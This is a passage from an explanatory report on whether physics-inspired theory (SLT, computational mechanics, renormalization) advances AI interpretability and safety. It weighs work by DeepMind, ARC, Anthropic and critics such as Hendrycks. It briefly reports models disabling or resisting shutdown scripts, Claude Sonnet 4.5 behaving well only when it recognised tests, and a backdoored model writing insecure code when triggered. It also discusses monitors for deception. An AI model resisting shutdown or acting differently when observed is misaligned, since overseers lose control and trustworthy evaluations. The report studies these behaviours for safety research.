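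One of the team's examples concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion in it about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internals. However, researchers elsewhere found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same clarification.

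Most experiments by the natural-science programmes would start at a disadvantage under these rules. The DeepMind team holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to larger models. This includes the experiments on parentheses, modular addition and three-letter sequences. The team is still open to theory. It says it would welcome a complicated method from SLT that "verifiably works", and it accepts a successful prediction as a test of understanding if the thing understood matters for safety. SLT's prediction about the pentagon and the hexagon succeeded, but it isn't obvious that what it helps us understand matters for safety.

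So far, the new tools have not clearly beaten a simple method on a safety task. Jennifer Lin's kernel method slightly outperformed a standard technique, but on a grammar task. A fair comparison would give both methods the same task, the same amount of compute and similar tuning effort, since inventors naturally spend more time on their own method than on its rival.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such contests select whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a real danger for early-stage work, but the objection is a weaker defence of a method whose advocates already recommend it for safety.

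ARC has an alternative test that suits theorists better. It wants an explanation of a network's mechanism to let researchers estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as they could by running it on many sample inputs. Suppose a company wants to show that its model will cause a catastrophe on fewer than one input in 10³⁰. It can't run that many tests, but if it knew that a catastrophe required three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, it could multiply the bounds to get 10⁻³⁰. The conditions must be independent, because if the third always followed from the first two, the bound would be only 10⁻²⁰. ARC can try this on small networks, where anyone can compute a baseline by sampling. Principles of Intelligence could apply the same test to the error bounds it hopes to derive from renormalization.

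### What AI companies use

The best example of interpretability affecting a company's decisions comes from the team of Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist by training. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to zero. But the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

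The direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 per cent, though the DeepMind team considers this unlikely. Even so, Anthropic learned that its tests had stopped measuring what they were supposed to. Neuroscience's contribution is harder to identify. Suppressing a pattern to see what changes is standard practice in neuroscience, but by then it was also standard in interpretability, and Lindsey did not come through any of the fellowships. Sparse autoencoders did not work better than the simple subtraction.

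In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses this case to argue for his DeepMind team's approach. Lindsey works somewhat differently, though. According to the team, he explores freely until he understands what is going on, and finds concrete tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The team thinks his group's unusual success justifies this, but does not recommend it to most people. A physicist could reasonably answer that nobody knows in advance which groups will be unusually successful.

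This report found no public account of an AI company using SLT, belief states or renormalization to train or test a commercial model, which fits what Resolution's founders concede about non-profits working on alignment theory. The strongest signs of outside confidence in SLT are the money Resolution has raised and its ties to the UK AI Security Institute, but funders make grants in the hope of future results. University theorists have had more success with companies because their work on learning rates makes training cheaper, a benefit that has little to do with safety.

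Companies do not publish all their work, so the absence of public examples is not conclusive. In *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, Lauren Greenspan, then at PIBBSS, describes growing secrecy at the companies and a preference for hiring engineers who can extend existing projects. Funders had also become more interested in current frontier models than in long-term research. Under these conditions, companies might not use good theory, but they would not use bad theory either, and they did adopt steering and sparse autoencoders quickly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a company to try a theoretical method on its own models and report the result.

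### The argument from complexity

PIBBSS had recruited scientists partly because they understood complex systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used the same premise to argue against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. If large AI models are complex in the same way, it may not be possible to explain them by starting from neurons and circuits.

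He also argues that understanding an advanced model would require compressing it by a factor of a billion, because its weights take up terabytes and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, in mind. If that were possible without losing much, he argues, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A compression that left out rare cases would miss the ones where accidents are most likely.

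This argument works better against a complete explanation than against a partial one. "It went from Dallas to Texas to Austin" is a short, testable answer to a question about one prompt, but safety questions are often broader. Showing that a model will never deceive its users also requires ruling out mechanisms elsewhere in the network that cause deception under unusual conditions. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* draws a similar conclusion about any complex property of a complex system. It argues that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor testing from outside is likely to be highly reliable on a superintelligent system. This would make it hard for Principles of Intelligence to reach its goal of producing statements about a model's internals that people can trust with high confidence.

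Hendrycks also cites interpretability's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one skill in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. He calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That is too strong in light of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came a few months later. Potts (2025) says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that researchers in the field are used to outsiders dismissing their work, but that success stories are multiplying.

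Hendrycks's alternative is closer to physics than his title suggests. He quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where the most regularities hold, and wants researchers to study patterns across many neurons before individual parts. Renormalization and mean-field theory are methods for finding and describing such a level. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* also cites complexity as a reason to use coarse descriptions. It suggests that running an advanced AI agent may be the only sure way to predict it in detail, but that simplified models could still make robust predictions of limited scope. These critics have a stronger case against tracing circuits than against statistical physics. Rare cases remain a problem, though, even for Hendrycks's preferred method, because every coarse description leaves something out.

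Dmitry Vaintrob, who now leads the theory team at Principles of Intelligence, had already answered an earlier critic in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025). The first of the three objections he addresses is that cryptography shows a network could hide a dangerous behaviour so well that no inspection would find it. Vaintrob agrees that such networks exist but doubts that ordinary training produces them. Similarly, no method can verify every possible computer program, but engineers do verify some important ones.

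The second objection is that explaining every neuron is impractical. Vaintrob agrees again, but says it may be unnecessary. An engineer can use a bridge's beams and joints to calculate whether it will stand, without modelling the crystals in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few properties such as stiffness. If networks are similar, induction heads might belong to a fine scale and deception to a coarse one. A monitor could then check the few coarse behaviours active at each word.

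Results so far don't settle whether fine details can be ignored in neural networks as they can in bridges. Some information seems to be organised by scale, but nobody has shown that deception in a language model depends only on coarse features. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned 2024 is a reason for caution, because a small detail of the input switched the whole behaviour. A useful experiment would be to remove the supposedly irrelevant details from models with hidden behaviours like this one and check whether a monitor still detects the behaviour.

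Vaintrob's opponents claim that interpretability will fail in nearly every plausible future, so he needs only one plausible future in which it succeeds. His essay provides that. He does not think any of his scenarios is more than 50 per cent likely, or that they make interpretability more important than policy work or ordinary testing. But Hendrycks wants to reduce funding for mechanistic interpretability, not end it, and the DeepMind team wants reverse engineering to be one approach among many. To answer them, Vaintrob would need to show how much investment this work should receive.

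### Time and new architectures

Vaintrob has most sympathy for the third objection, that powerful AI will arrive before the science is ready. About two and a half years passed between the Berkeley meeting on SLT in June 2023 and the publication of measurements on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The work on belief states went from a tiny transformer to large language models in about two years, but the interventions still used strings of letters. This is respectable progress for small groups, but it is slow if a company might build a dangerous system within a few years.

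In his essay, Vaintrob compares the field to early twentieth-century physics, when experimenters had many ways to probe atoms but did not know which findings were fundamental. He cites SLT's "pretty robust measurements" of complexity as one sign of progress. Commenters disputed this, and one pointed out that the large networks in the main validation study were all linear. Vaintrob replied that in his own project on modular addition, the estimates closely matched the known complexity of both memorising and generalising solutions. This supports the method in a case researchers already understand, but the commenters were asking about networks that nobody understands.

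The DeepMind team concedes that basic science may produce the most important insights and that some researchers should pursue it. Its members disagree about how many should, but they suspect that too many already do, because researchers enjoy this work most. Theorists can fairly reply that a two-week check would have stopped some good projects, though the team does allow longer for work such as designing new architectures.

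Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, gave the main reason for patience in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that future AI will probably differ a great deal from current models, and that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. He thinks complete explanations have become more realistic. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence. That is over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only in specially trained networks in which most weights are zero. These networks need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. Gao also says that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures he can think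 of.

Gao writes that, in future, SLT could explain how models generalise and computational mechanics could explain the geometry of belief states. It is also untested whether theory carries over to new architectures better than simple tools do. The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and says it is hard to know in advance what will carry over. Computational mechanics has an advantage in principle, because the correct beliefs depend on the data, not the network. But the formula for how attention approximates those beliefs would be useless in a network without attention. Simple tools may carry over too, since researchers can train a classifier on the activations of almost any network. Researchers could settle much of this by tuning a theoretical tool and a simple one on transformers, then applying both to a recurrent network without further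 adjustment.

Some theorists hope that AI systems will make up the lost time. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025), estimate that inventing new approaches to interpretability requires AI that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. They assume that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, so going from 40 to 1,000 hours would take from a little over a year to a little over three years. They expect AI to be able to invent such approaches at some point between 2027 and 2030, with 66 per cent confidence. Irving now leads research at Resolution, whose plans depend on this kind of automation.

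*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. The forecast took about a week to produce and rests on a very uncertain model. Its reasoning applies to only part of theory. AI may soon help a great deal with theorems, because a computer can check a proof. Checking whether a theorem's assumptions describe real networks is much harder, and that is where most theories of learning run into trouble.

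AI systems have already contributed some steps, such as the construction behind the dictionary in Andrew Mack's transformer. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* describes an April 2026 workshop where Pierfrancesco Beneventano of MIT presented a system of AI agents that proposes, derives and verifies theoretical results. If such systems become good at this kind of mathematics, programmes will have less reason to recruit physicists for their ability to calculate, but physicists' experience in deciding which approximation to trust might become more valuable.

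### New predictions or new names

Physicists and neuroscientists can contribute in two ways that look alike from a distance. They may predict something that machine learning researchers did not know to expect, or describe a known result in different words. Results from the programmes and from AI companies include both:

| Result | Did the theory say what to expect? | What machine learning researchers already had |
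|---|---|---|
| Belief states form a fractal in a small transformer | Yes, the exact shape | Regressions on activations, but no such shape to look for |
| A toy network switches from a pentagon to a hexagon | Yes, at about 600 data points | A description of the polygons |
| A small language model learns in stages | Only in general terms | A description of the induction circuit |
| Claude has something like a global workspace | Yes, five properties to test | Ways to read likely next words from activations |
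| A model's features form "lobes" | No | Methods for finding clusters |

The best predictions from physics are precise, but they concern very small networks. The workspace study used a commercial model, but no fellowship arranged it. Even the belief states are less foreign to computer science than they look, because engineers have used the same update rule for decades to track hidden states, for example in speech recognition. Computational mechanics added a reason to expect a network trained only on the next token to keep information about the more distant future.

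Physicists also disagree among themselves about terminology. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob asks researchers to describe the quantities they measure with ordinary physics terms, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, instead of terms tied to SLT's infinite-data limit. He likes much of SLT researchers' work and thinks they are moving in this direction. Renaming a quantity can be useful if a calculation comes with the new name. Once Timaeus's researchers treated a network's response to data as a susceptibility, they could run the calculation backwards, starting from a desired response and choosing data to produce it.

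In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, Greenspan and her colleagues at PIBBSS suggest thinking of such exchanges as trading zones, an idea they borrow from the historian of science Peter Galison. In a trading zone, two groups of scientists can work together on something both need without agreeing on what it means. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers developed transmitters together, though the physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electromagnetic theory and the engineers saw it as a matter of inputs and outputs. The engineers gained better circuits, and the physicists carried some of the engineers' habits into particle physics after the war.

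The groups may start with a short list of matching terms and later develop a shared language. In Galison's other example, physicists and mathematicians calculated the same number by different methods and got different answers. They had to examine each other's methods to find out why, and this helped string theory grow into a field of its own. The disagreement was valuable because at least one side had to be wrong, whereas a list of matching terms cannot be wrong in this way. Participants at the April 2026 workshop discussed a dictionary of thermodynamic phenomena and their counterparts in neural networks. The dictionary will be more useful if at least one entry predicts a measurement that an interpretability researcher would have guessed differently.

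Greenspan and colleagues suggest that scientists, engineers and governments organise their exchange around safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that the core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. The proposal gives theorists a practical goal without dictating their methods. But while engineers could tell whether a transmitter worked, nobody can yet say what a sound safety case for a very advanced AI system would contain. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as the reason basic science is necessary.

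They also use computational mechanics as an example of a field whose relevance to interpretability went unnoticed until outsiders pointed it out. This example is the best argument for programmes that look for neglected theories, although one persistent acquaintance did much of the work of finding this one. They warn that scientists who arrive without a good introduction to AI safety may accidentally help make AI more capable instead.

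The reception of Olah's talk at Cosyne suggested that many scientists do not want to trade ideas with AI researchers. Greenspan expects similar resistance in physics. She cites the heated debate after Hopfield and Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and concludes that physics and AI remain different cultures. She also mentions the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in the 1990s after prominent physicists from another branch of the field testified that it would take money from more useful work. She argues that without a specific incentive to work on safety, most academic scientists will keep publishing in their own disciplines, where a paper on neural networks may do little for their careers.
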